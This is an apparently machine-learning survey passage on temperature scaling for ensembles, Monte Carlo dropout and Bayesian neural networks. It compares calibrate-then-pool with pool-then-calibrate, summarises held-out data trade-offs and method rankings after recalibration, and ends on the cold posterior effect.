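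With three independent members, a single temperature no longer calibrates the pool exactly. When all three agree, the pool's confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 98.5%. When they split two against one, its confidence is 60% and its accuracy is 80%. The best single temperature is about 0.31, which changes the confidences to 98.8% and 78.6%.

Now suppose the two members are over-confident and give 95% to the answers their cues point to, although they are still right only 80% of the time. When they agree, the pool's confidence is 95% and its accuracy is 94.1%, so it needs almost no correction. Calibrating each member with T = 2.12, which brings 95% down to 80%, would make the pool much worse calibrated, because its confidence when they agree would fall back to 80% while its accuracy stayed at 94.1%.

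### Where the temperature can go

There are three main ways to combine averaging with temperature scaling. We can calibrate each member and then average, using a separate temperature T_m fitted to that member's own NLL:

p = (1/M) · Σ_m softmax(z_m / T_m)

We can use one shared temperature inside the average, chosen to minimise the NLL of the pooled prediction:

p = (1/M) · Σ_m softmax(z_m / T)

Or we can average first and then calibrate the result, which Rahaman and Thiery call pool-then-calibrate:

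p = softmax( log[ (1/M) · Σ_m softmax(z_m) ] / T )

In the example with calibrated members, calibrating each member separately changes nothing, so the pool stays under-confident. Applying a shared temperature of 0.5 to the members raises the probability each gives to its answer to 94.1%, which makes the members over-confident but the pool exactly calibrated. Pooling first and then calibrating gives the same final probabilities without changing the members.

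Pool-then-calibrate can never change the top answer, because it only rescales the averaged prediction. Either kind of scaling before the average can change it. Suppose three members give answer A probabilities of 95%, 40% and 20%, and the rest to B. The average for A is 51.7%, so A wins. With a shared temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become 99.7%, 30.8% and 5.9%, which average 45.5%, so B wins. Applying the same temperature to the average instead would raise A to 53.3%. As the shared temperature approaches zero, each member puts all its probability on its top answer, and the average becomes a majority vote.

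Such changes are rare in practice. On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales found that scaling the members before averaging changed the accuracy of four ensembles by at most 0.04 percentage points. Still, *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) applies temperature scaling to the combined labels of several human annotators, partly because this leaves the chosen labels unchanged.

Pool-then-calibrate is also easier to fit. Its NLL is convex in 1/T, and the fit needs only the stored pooled probabilities. A shared temperature requires averaging the members again at every temperature tried, and its NLL may not be convex. For example, if two members disagree on a yes-or-no question, their average approaches 50% both as T goes to zero and as T grows without limit. Rahaman and Thiery therefore searched a grid of 100 temperatures between 0.01 and 10.

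The idea of correcting a forecast after averaging predates pool-then-calibrate. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes a "beta-transformed linear pool", which averages the forecasters' cumulative distributions and then passes the average through a curve with two adjustable parameters. When both parameters are 1, the curve leaves the average unchanged.

### Rahaman and Thiery's experiments

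Rahaman and Thiery studied ensembles of 30 networks trained on very little data, where calibration problems tend to be worse and training many networks is practical. For CIFAR-10 they used 950 examples for training and 50 for fitting the temperature, and for CIFAR-100 they used 4,700 and 300. They repeated the fit with 50 different validation sets to see how much the choice of held-out examples mattered.

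They trained the networks with mixup, which blends pairs of images and blends their labels in the same proportions. A blend might be labelled 70% cat and 30% dog, so the network learns to spread out its probability. With 1,000 images of the ten classes, mixup raised the accuracy of a single network from 63.7% to 66.5% and reduced its ECE from 20.7% to 7.0%. It also tended to leave the networks under-confident, and averaging then made them more so:

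| Dataset (labelled examples) | Accuracy, single → pooled | ECE, single | ECE, pooled | ECE, pooled then scaled | NLL, pooled → scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (1,000) | 66.5% → 70.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 4.9% | 0.961 → 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 (5,000) | 46.8% → 55.3% | 5.4% | 17.8% | 2.1% | 1.911 → 1.787 |
| Retinal photographs (5,000) | 61.3% → 64.4% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 0.641 → 0.637 |
| Imagenette, ten classes of photographs (1,000) | 78.7% → 80.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 3.5% | 0.753 → 0.638 |
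| MNIST, handwritten digits (500) | 89.3% → 90.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.351 → 0.306 |

Averaging raised the ECE on all five datasets, even though accuracy, NLL and the Brier score improved. Most of the increase came from the first few members. On the ten-class images, the ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen. The fitted temperature was below 1 in every experiment. With only fifty held-out images, the ECE after scaling on the ten-class images varied by about 2.9 points between validation sets. Fitting the temperature on the training images, to avoid holding any out, did not improve calibration.

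Rahaman and Thiery found that calibrating each member and then averaging did worse than either pool-then-calibrate or a shared temperature, which performed about equally well. The shared temperature worked by making the members slightly over-confident, as in the two-member example. Replacing the mean with a median, or with a mean that drops outlying predictions, did not consistently help. They recommend pool-then-calibrate because it is slightly simpler than a shared temperature.

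Little data and mixup are not necessary for the effect. Rahaman and Thiery also trained networks on the full 100-class dataset without mixup, which left them moderately over-confident:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
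| Pool-then-calibrate | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Averaging over-confident networks reduced the ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%, the result that gave ensembles their reputation for good calibration. Averaging calibrated networks raised the ECE from 2.1% to 13.2%. Averaging the networks first and then calibrating the ensemble (pool-then-calibrate) gave a higher ECE than the calibrated single networks had, but a much lower NLL because the ensemble is much more accurate.

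Averaging can lower confidence in the same way in approximate Bayesian methods. Using mixup and the full CIFAR datasets, Rahaman and Thiery tested Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. On CIFAR-100, averaging raised the ECE from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout and from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (McAfee and Barnes, 2025) found the effect in a climate problem. McAfee and Barnes trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict which of four phases the El Niño cycle would be in, one to 24 months ahead. The members were well calibrated, but the ensembles had a worse ECE than almost all of them. The ensembles were most under-confident for forecasts up to about five months ahead, so they fitted a separate temperature for each number of months ahead. This brought the ensembles'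 ECE back within the range of their members'.

Another remedy is to change the training. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found that mixup and ensembling compound each other's under-confidence, and that label smoothing, which moves some of each training label's probability to the other classes, does the same. They then applied mixup only to classes on which the model was over-confident. For four-member ensembles trained on the ten-class images with another augmentation method as well, ordinary mixup raised the ECE from 1.0% to 1.7%, while selective mixup reduced it to 0.45%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE further on ordinary test images but not on corrupted ones, and the best point at which to apply the temperature may also differ when the data change.

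### Choosing held-out data for a shared temperature

A temperature for the whole ensemble needs examples that no member has trained on. This conflicts with a common way of training ensembles, in which each member holds out a different part of the data so that every example helps to train most of the members. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, compared three arrangements:

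- With a shared holdout, all members leave out the same examples. The whole ensemble can be tested on them, but no member learns from them.
- With disjoint holdouts, each member leaves out different examples. Every example trains all the members but one, so there is nothing on which to test even two members together.
- With overlapping holdouts, the members form a ring, and each shares half of its held-out examples with each neighbour. Neighbouring pairs can be tested together, and every example still trains most of the ensemble.

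They fitted temperatures with the shared and overlapping holdouts on four tasks, using ensembles of four networks for images and molecular graphs and eight for tabular data and news articles. The table gives the ECE of the ensembles with a shared holdout of 5%:

| Task | No scaling | Each member calibrated | One shared temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Molecular graphs | 2.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
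| Forest cover, tabular | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| News articles | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

On the news articles, calibrating members separately reduced the average ECE of the individual networks from 3.8% to 1.6%, but doubled the ECE of their averaged prediction. The shared temperature was at least as good as separate ones on every task, but it clearly helped only on the images, and the graph ensemble did worse with it than with no scaling. Only about 164 examples make up 5% of the graph dataset.

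These gains are much smaller than Rahaman and Thiery's. Fredsgaard and Schmidt's ensembles had fewer members, did not use mixup and mostly had far more training data, so they were close to calibrated before scaling.

The held-out data also had a cost. The next table shows the image ensemble with a shared holdout of different sizes:

| Held out | Images | Error rate | NLL, no scaling | NLL, shared temperature | ECE, shared temperature |
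|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100 | 4.07% | 0.130 | 1.052 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 4.08% | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4.26% | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 4.65% | 0.145 | 0.144 | 0.6% |

With 100 held-out images, scaling made the average NLL eight times higher, with very large variation between runs. This is probably because in some runs the ensemble got nearly every held-out image right, which pushes the temperature towards zero. With 5% held out, scaling improved the NLL by 0.001, but training on fewer images had already worsened it by 0.005. Fredsgaard and Schmidt recommend a shared holdout of about 1–5%.

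When the held-out share was large, overlapping holdouts raised the error rate less than a shared holdout did. With half of the graphs held out, the unscaled ensemble's error rate was 18.9%, against 20.8% with a shared holdout. But the temperatures were less accurate. With 5% of the data held out, the ECE after joint scaling was 0.7% on images and 2.8% on news articles, compared with 0.5% and 2.1% for the shared holdout. This is probably because the temperature is fitted to pairs of members. Averaging two members reduces confidence less than averaging four or eight, so a temperature that suits a pair is too high for the full ensemble.

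Fredsgaard and Schmidt also compared a shared temperature with pool-then-calibrate, using a 5% shared holdout. The two methods gave almost the same best temperature, NLL and ECE on all four tasks. The comparison used a single run per task, but its results agree with Rahaman and Thiery's. Fredsgaard and Schmidt used the shared temperature in their main experiments because it lets them inspect the scaled members individually.

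Tuning the training for the ensemble as a whole can have a similar effect to temperature scaling. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, usually makes networks less prone to over-fitting. On three of the four tasks, the best weight decay for the ensemble was lower than the best for a single network, and on the images, using the lower value reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.9% to 0.6%. Finding this value required training a whole ensemble for each candidate. Stopping the training when the ensemble's NLL stops improving takes much less compute. This let the members train past their individual best points, which generally made their own NLL worse and the ensemble's better. Temperature scaling on the same held-out data then brought no consistent further improvement.

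## Experiments that compare Bayesian and ensemble methods after recalibration

Methods that average networks differ in how over-confident or under-confident their predictions are, and fitting a single temperature can remove much of this miscalibration. A fair comparison therefore applies temperature scaling to every method's predictions first. The experiments in this section do this on test images from the same distribution as the training images.

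### Why comparing raw predictions can mislead

Suppose model A answers every yes-or-no question with 80% confidence and gets 80% right, while model B always gives 99% confidence and gets 85% right. Their NLLs are 0.50 and 0.70, so A looks better. A temperature of 2.65 lowers B's confidence to 85% and its NLL to 0.42, while A's best temperature is 1, so its NLL stays at 0.50. B is right more often, but before scaling its over-confidence made its NLL worse than A's.

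Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, found reversals of this kind in real comparisons. In one, they gave each member of a deep ensemble a different random crop of the same test image, a technique called test-time augmentation. On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, the crops improved accuracy but worsened the NLL at T = 1. When each version was scaled with its own best temperature, the ensemble with crops had the better NLL. The ensemble's best temperature was close to 1 without crops, but the usual ImageNet crops are severe and moved it away from 1. Milder crops avoided this problem, but severe crops followed by temperature scaling could give better final predictions.

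Scaling also changed the ranking of methods on the CIFAR images. On CIFAR-100, deep ensembles moved into first place for two of the four architectures. On CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network came close to Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation for three of the four. Much of the apparent advantage of these Bayesian methods came from a better default temperature.

Ashukha and colleagues concluded that log-likelihoods are comparable only when each method is at its optimal temperature. The resulting score, called calibrated NLL here, mostly reflects accuracy. Across methods on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log-likelihood and accuracy rose from 0.86 before scaling to 0.96 after it. Rankings by calibration error were unreliable even at the optimal temperature, because they changed with the number of bins and the cut-off for ignoring small probabilities.

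The score needs held-out labels, and CIFAR has only a training set and a test set. Holding out training images would weaken the networks and make them incomparable with published ones. Ashukha and colleagues instead split the test set randomly in half, fitted T on each half and scored it on the other. They averaged the results over five random splits to reduce the noise from any one split. This avoids scoring images with a temperature fitted to them, but it assumes that several thousand labelled images are available without shrinking the training set. Those images might otherwise have been used for training, and Fredsgaard and Schmidt's image ensembles lost more from training on fewer images than they gained from scaling.

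### How many trained networks a method is worth

An NLL of 0.75 is hard to interpret without a reference point, so Ashukha and colleagues defined the *deep ensemble equivalent* of a method as the smallest number of independently trained networks that, when averaged, match the method's calibrated NLL. They interpolated between whole numbers, so the equivalent can be a fraction such as 2.5. For the reference ensembles, they trained 128 networks for each combination of four architectures and two CIFAR datasets, 1,024 in all, and another 50 for ImageNet.

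The table gives the calibrated NLL for one of the architectures, a WideResNet, on CIFAR-100. A deep ensemble of five networks reaches 0.623. The last column shows which ensemble sizes with published scores each method's score falls between.

| Method | 1 member | 10 members | 100 members | 100 members are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.797 | 0.595 | 0.571 | 100 networks |
| Snapshot ensemble | 0.859 | 0.633 | 0.582 | 10 to 100 |
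| Cyclical SGLD | 0.813 | 0.654 | 0.583 | 10 to 100 |
| Fast geometric ensemble | 0.770 | 0.630 | 0.596 | just under 10 |
| SWAG | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.614 | 5 to 10 |
| Variational inference | 1.004 | 0.727 | 0.685 | 1 to 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.823 | 0.760 | 0.751 | 1 to 5 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.789 | barely more than 1 |

Snapshot ensembles and cyclical SGLD, a form of MCMC, save weights during one long training run while repeatedly raising and lowering the step size. Each large step can move the network to a different solution. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG also collect weights during training, but they stay closer to one solution. The last three methods add random variation to one trained set of weights, and they gain little after the first few members. With 100 members, the Laplace approximation has an error rate of 19.4%, compared with 19.3% for a single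 ordinary network and 15.8% for the deep ensemble.

This pattern held across the datasets, with some exceptions. Snapshot ensembles stopped improving early on ImageNet, probably because of a poor step-size schedule. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues took this as a sign that their independent networks needed longer training or different step sizes. A method's equivalent number of independent networks therefore depends on how well those networks are trained.

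The score also counts only the computation used for prediction. On CIFAR, the methods that save weights along a training run needed two to five times fewer training epochs than deep ensembles of equal quality, but could require up to 25 times as much computation for each prediction.

Averaging one ordinary network's predictions over random augmentations of the input can match some methods built around one solution. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 random flips and crops lowered the network's calibrated NLL from 0.223 to 0.166. Dropout with 100 members and the same augmentation reached 0.167, so dropout gave no further improvement. Variational inference did better, at 0.154, but five independent networks came close to that without augmentation, at 0.158.

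Later work supports comparing methods at the best temperature but qualifies the advice that scaling "is a must even for ensembles". The small, nearly calibrated ensembles of Fredsgaard and Schmidt gained little from scaling, and one got worse. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) compares a new Laplace method with a temperature-scaled single network as a control. The control had a slightly lower classwise ECE (the average of the calibration errors for each class) than the new method, and deep ensembles had the lowest. If a Bayesian method beats only an unscaled network, the network's lack of temperature scaling may therefore explain the advantage.

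### Temperature scaling of Monte Carlo dropout

In *Well-calibrated Model Uncertainty with Temperature Scaling for Dropout Variational Inference*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2019) fitted a temperature directly to dropout predictions. They placed dropout before the last layer, switched off each unit with probability 0.5, and ran every image through the network 25 times. They applied the same temperature to every pass before averaging, and fitted it on validation images.

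They wanted to calibrate the entropy of the prediction as well as its confidence, since the entropy takes all the classes into account. Dividing the entropy by log C, its largest possible value with C classes, gives an uncertainty between 0 and 1. They call this uncertainty perfectly calibrated if predictions with an uncertainty of 0.2 are wrong 20% of the time. The *uncertainty calibration error* (UCE) measures the departure from this:

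UCE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |error rate(b) − average uncertainty(b)|

The bins group predictions by uncertainty, and the rest follows the ECE. The results with 15 bins were:

| Dataset and network | ECE, single network, before → after | ECE, dropout, before → after | UCE, dropout, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 9.0% → 1.4% | 8.4% → 0.5% | 7.6% → 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 29.6% → 3.5% | 24.6% → 1.9% | 30.3% → 2.4% |
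| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 30.6% → 6.1% | 24.0% → 2.9% | 29.6% → 2.7% |

Averaging over dropout reduced the ECE by at most 6.6 percentage points, while temperature scaling the single network reduced it by up to 26. Doing both gave the lowest ECE each time, about a third to a half of the scaled single network's ECE. These networks were far more over-confident than the ensembles in the previous section, so temperature scaling had much more to correct.

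The UCE is hard to interpret because a perfectly calibrated model usually has a UCE above zero. Suppose a two-class model always predicts with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its UCE is 0.37, because its entropy is 47% of the maximum and it is wrong only 10% of the time. With ten classes and the remaining 10% probability spread evenly over the other nine, the UCE is 0.14, and with 100 classes it is 0.07. This probably explains why scaling left a UCE of 5.3% on CIFAR-10 even though the ECE was almost zero.

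The follow-up, *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (Laves, Ihler and colleagues, 2020), shows the same conflict. Laves and colleagues used Gaussian dropout, which adds continuous noise to each layer's output instead of switching units off. They fitted the corrections on 5,000 images and measured both errors separately for each class.

| Dataset and network | Classwise ECE, uncorrected | Classwise ECE, temperature | Classwise ECE, small network | Classwise UCE, uncorrected → temperature |
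|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% → 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 10.1% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 9.5% → 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-101 | 20.5% | 10.8% | 32.9% | 23.2% → 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | 32.4% | 12.9% | 48.9% | 37.1% → 13.9% |
| SVHN, ResNet-34 | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 2.1% → 3.5% |
| SVHN, DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.5% → 5.1% |

On the house numbers dataset, temperature scaling improved the ECE but worsened the UCE. Laves and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling can slightly harm a model that is already well calibrated, but on this dataset only the UCE, which is based on entropy, supports that conclusion.

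The "small network" in the table is a correction that passes the logits through two extra layers. With 100 classes it has about 20,000 weights, and it classified every calibration image correctly, which left the test predictions worse calibrated than before. Vector scaling, which uses one multiplier per class, always had an ECE within 0.14 percentage points of that from a single temperature. Guo and colleagues had found both patterns in single networks, and dropout averaging did not change them.

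Laves and colleagues also used the entropy to reject uncertain predictions. Before scaling, few predictions had high entropy, so lowering the threshold had little effect at first. After scaling, the error rate fell almost in proportion to the threshold, which made it easier to choose a sensible threshold. This does not show that scaling made the entropy better at identifying mistakes. Ashukha and colleagues point out that a fixed confidence threshold rejects different numbers of predictions at different temperatures, and they recommend comparing methods after each has rejected the same share.

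The 2019 paper also states that scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, which holds for each dropout pass but not always for their average.

### Corrections that bend the logits

Temperature scaling multiplies every gap between logits by the same factor. In *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, Qian, Liang and Adams (2025) looked for a slightly more flexible correction that keeps what they consider the useful property of softening.

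They call that property *homogenisation*. A prediction becomes more homogenous if some cut-off splits the classes into two groups, where every class above the cut-off loses probability, no class at or below it loses any, and the upper group still ranks above the lower one. For example, a temperature of 2 turns 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% into 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%, so the top class loses probability and the other two gain. Qian and colleagues prove that homogenisation never lowers the entropy and never raises the confidence. A correction that applies one increasing function to every logit has this property if the function's slope never exceeds 1, because then no gap between logits can grow.

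They used a softplus function:

g(z) = −(c/a) · log(1 + exp(−a(z − b)))

Its slope is close to c for logits far below b and falls towards zero for logits far above b, and a sets how sharply it falls. The function therefore shrinks the gaps between large logits more than the gaps between small ones. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 65.3%, 24.0% and 10.7%. The gap between the top two logits shrinks from 2 to 1, and the gap between the lower two shrinks from 1 to 0.81. When b is very large, the slope is c everywhere, so the function becomes temperature scaling with T = 1/c.

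Qian and colleagues compared three versions. The first sets c to 1, which guarantees homogenisation. The second fits c freely, which allows some predictions to become more certain. The third, the temperature-limited version, fits an ordinary temperature T, sets c to 1/T and then fits a and b. It therefore softens every prediction at least as much as scaling by T would.

A Bayesian prediction consists of many sampled logit vectors, and the experiments included three ways to apply the recalibration function. The first transforms each sampled vector before averaging. The second transforms only the mean vector, then shifts all the samples by the same amount, so their spread is unchanged. The third transforms the logarithm of the pooled probabilities, as pool-then-calibrate does.

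The experiments used five architectures on CIFAR-100, with 200 dropout samples per image. Qian and colleagues fitted the corrections on 8,000 of the 10,000 test images, tested them on the other 2,000, and repeated this with 20 random splits. For single predictions, ordinary temperature scaling had a higher ECE than all three softplus versions on every architecture. Fitting c freely did not help further, which suggests that the bend in the function matters more than the extra parameter.

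The advantage was smaller for averaged predictions. When the function shifted the samples, temperature scaling and the softplus versions had similar ECEs on three of the architectures, although the temperature-limited version was never worse than plain temperature scaling. Clear gains remained on some networks, especially Xception. The averaged predictions had a lower ECE than the single ones before recalibration, which left less error for a more flexible function to correct. The three ways of applying the function differed little, but for plain temperature scaling, shifting the samples always gave a lower ECE than transforming each one.

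The temperature-limited version tended to be slightly under-confident, more so when the correction acted on the mean or the pooled probabilities. Users who want to avoid under-confidence may prefer the plain temperature. The experiment also favoured flexible corrections by using 8,000 labelled images, which few users can spare, and it tested only dropout.

Qian and colleagues also measured how well the entropy separated CIFAR-100 test images from images of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. Temperature scaling and the temperature-limited version did equally well, and both did better than the other two. On Xception, applying the free version to each sample improved ECE on the CIFAR-100 images but also lowered the entropy of the averaged prediction for 69% of the house numbers, making those predictions more certain.

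Softening every sample's prediction can still make the average sharper. Qian and colleagues construct a three-class case in which the average is almost perfectly even, and halving all the logits changes it to 34.1%, 34.1% and 31.9%, which has slightly lower entropy. They never saw this happen with a homogenising function in their experiments.

### What a temperature cannot supply

Pool-then-calibrate applies a temperature only to the averaged probabilities. Suppose two members both give a class 70% for one image, but give it 95% and 45% for another. Both averages are 70%, so the two images get the same probability at any temperature. The members agree that the first image is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) but disagree on the second, which suggests that the training data did not settle the answer (epistemic uncertainty). *JUCAL* (2026) fits a separate scaling factor for each type of uncertainty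 in an ensemble, so it can increase one while reducing the other.

A single scaled network has no such disagreement to adjust. The 2025 Laplace paper notes that temperature scaling, which it uses as a control, can be a strong competitor on NLL but defines no posterior to sample from.

Temperature scaling also cannot restore accuracy, as Ryum and Kang (2026) show most clearly in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*. They took pairs of Bayesian networks trained independently by mean-field variational inference and moved in small steps from one network's distribution over weights to the other's, interpolating the mean and standard deviation of every weight. Such paths matter for merging models because a merged network takes its weights from somewhere along one.

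At each of 25 points, they tested the single network with every weight at its mean and the averaged prediction of 128 networks drawn from the distribution. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the NLL along the path exceeds a straight line between the NLLs of its two ends. To remove differences in confidence, they fitted a new temperature for each predictor at every point on 2,000 test images and measured the NLL on the other 8,000. For the averaged prediction, the 128 networks shared one temperature, which was applied before averaging.

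Temperature scaling limits the height of any remaining loss barrier. A very high temperature gives each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 10%, for an NLL of log 10 = 2.30, so the best temperature never has to give a higher NLL on the images used to fit it. Suppose a network in the middle of the path is right only 10% of the time but always gives its predicted class a probability of 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes. Its NLL is 4.06. Scaling lowers this to 2.30 by removing the penalty for confident mistakes, but the scaled predictions contain no information about the image.

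Ryum and Kang trained a small residual network at its normal width and at 8, 16 and 32 times that width, with three pairs of networks at each width. As the width grew, the calibrated barrier of the mean network fell, but the barrier of the averaged prediction stayed large. At the two greatest widths, drawing the weights at random lowered accuracy by about 54 percentage points more in the middle of the path than at its ends. Ryum and Kang don't report what share of the barrier temperature scaling alone removes, but the gap between the predictors was present with and without calibration.

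They traced the gap to the size of the random weight noise relative to each layer's signal. In the middle of the path, a layer's weights are the average of two separately trained sets. Each set responds mainly to the part of the input that comes from its own network, which halves the signal's energy relative to the input. The two outputs are also nearly perpendicular, so averaging them halves it again. The noise stays the same size, so its energy relative to the signal becomes about four times as large.

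Halving the standard deviations in the middle of the path should therefore cancel the effect. Ryum and Kang shrank them gradually toward the middle, leaving the original networks at both ends unchanged. This removed most of the calibrated barrier, though the remaining barrier was still higher than the mean network's. Without any temperature scaling, the barrier fell from 1.66 to 0.90 at 16 times the normal width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times. These reductions come from narrowing the distribution over weights, which is closer to changing the posterior temperature, discussed in the next section, than to changing a predictive temperature.

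The noise explanation fits the widest networks best. Doubling the standard deviations at the ends of the path also quadruples the relative noise there, and at 32 times the normal width this reduced accuracy about as much as sampling did in the middle. At 16 times the normal width, sampling in the middle still reduced accuracy by about 15 points more than doubling did at the ends. The evidence covers one main architecture and one dataset. The training data had also barely influenced the standard deviations, whose typical value was almost the same in two control runs when training used only the term that pulls the weights towards the prior. Distributions shaped more by the data might behave differently.

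## What Fortuin and colleagues found about temperature in Bayesian deep learning

Vincent Fortuin, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Technology Nuremberg, has studied with several groups of co-authors how temperature affects the predictions of Bayesian neural networks. Three of their papers, from 2021 to 2026, deal at length with the posterior temperature, which acts on the distribution over weights. Their evidence concerns the quality of the averaged predictions before correction. The researchers did not fit a temperature to finished predictions in any of these papers, so the evidence does not test the correction described in the previous sections.

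### Two operations with one name

A posterior temperature T raises the product of prior and likelihood to the power 1/T:

p_T(w|D) ∝ [p(D|w) · p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1, p_T is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. A T below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, which is more concentrated on the most probable weights, while a T above 1 gives a "warm" posterior, which is more spread out. One then draws members from p_T and averages their predictions as usual.

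Suppose a posterior contains only three networks, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and there are two possible answers, A and B. The first network gives A a probability of 90%, and the other two give it 20%. The weighted average for A is 48%, so the prediction is B. A posterior temperature of 0.5 squares the networks' probabilities and renormalises them to 47.1%, 26.5% and 26.5%. This raises the average for A to 52.9%, so the prediction becomes A. A predictive temperature of 0.5, applied to the original average, would lower A from 48% to 46%, so the prediction would still be B, with slightly more confidence.

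| | Predictive temperature, applied to the average | Posterior temperature |
|---|---|---|
| What it rescales | The finished probabilities | The distribution over weights |
| Top answer | Never changes | Can change |
| As T approaches zero | Every answer becomes 100% confident | Only the most probable network remains |
| Cost of trying a new value | Arithmetic on stored probabilities | Usually new sampling or training |

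Some researchers raise only the likelihood, not the prior, to the power 1/T, which gives a "tempered" posterior. Raising a Gaussian prior to the power 1/T multiplies its variance by T, so with a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is a tempered posterior with a narrower prior.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two networks at many temperatures. One was ResNet-20, which sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes, and the other sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative. Their sampler is a form of MCMC. At each step it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, as in ordinary training, then adds random noise whose variance is proportional to T. For the images, they made 1,500 passes through the training data and averaged the predictions of 27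 networks collected along the way.

At T = 1 the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. Accuracy and NLL improved clearly below T = 0.1, and the averaged predictions were still better than the single network's at T = 0.0001. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues named this improvement below T = 1 the cold posterior effect.

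The effect is awkward for Bayesian theory, because T = 1 should predict best on average if the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate. A temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting every training example ten times, which greatly overstates the evidence in the data. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors with little comment, in one case because of a programming mistake. One of these papers was by Ashukha and colleagues, who multiplied the term that pulls the weights towards the prior by a factor between 0.00001 and 0.001 in their variational inference. The variational results in the previous section therefore came from a very cold posterior.

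Wenzel and colleagues considered inaccurate sampling, a bad likelihood and a bad prior as possible causes. To test the sampling, they generated artificial data from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be optimal. On small networks their sampler did best at T = 1 and agreed closely with a slower method that corrects its own errors. On the real data, changing the number of examples per step from 32 to 256 did not remove the effect.

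They had more reason to suspect the prior, which gave every weight an independent Gaussian distribution. When they drew a ResNet-20 at random from this prior, it typically gave high probability to the same few classes regardless of the image. But changing the variance of the Gaussian did not remove the effect, and larger networks needed lower temperatures. They did not determine the cause.

### Exact sampling, data augmentation and curated labels

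Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to remove the doubt about sampling. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the posterior surface and rejects moves that the simulation got wrong. Unlike samplers that need less computation, it uses the whole training set at every step. They ran it on 512 specialised chips, and the CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. Separate runs gave similar predictions for most test inputs, although some weights clearly differed between runs.

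At T = 1, these networks had better accuracy and likelihood than both ordinary training and deep ensembles on two image datasets and the film reviews. Izmailov and colleagues then varied T on the film reviews, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures they tried. Cooling improved only the ECE, and only slightly.

Fortuin and colleagues traced their disagreement with Wenzel and colleagues largely to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they reran the earlier code without augmentation, the cold posterior effect disappeared. Their explanation is that the copies increase the amount of training data, while the likelihood still includes each image only once. A narrower posterior would then be appropriate, and cooling narrows the posterior.

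Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, summarise a related explanation by Laurence Aitchison. Several people check the labels of standard image datasets, so the labels contain less noise than the usual likelihood assumes. The probability that three independent people all answer "cat" is the cube of the probability that one does, and cubing the likelihood is the same as giving it a temperature of one third.

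Neither explanation seems complete. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) found that cooling raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 slightly without augmentation, from 89.1% to 89.9%, and much more with it, from 88.4% to 92.8%. They also cite Seth Nabarro and colleagues, who built a likelihood that properly accounts for augmentation and still found that cooling helped.

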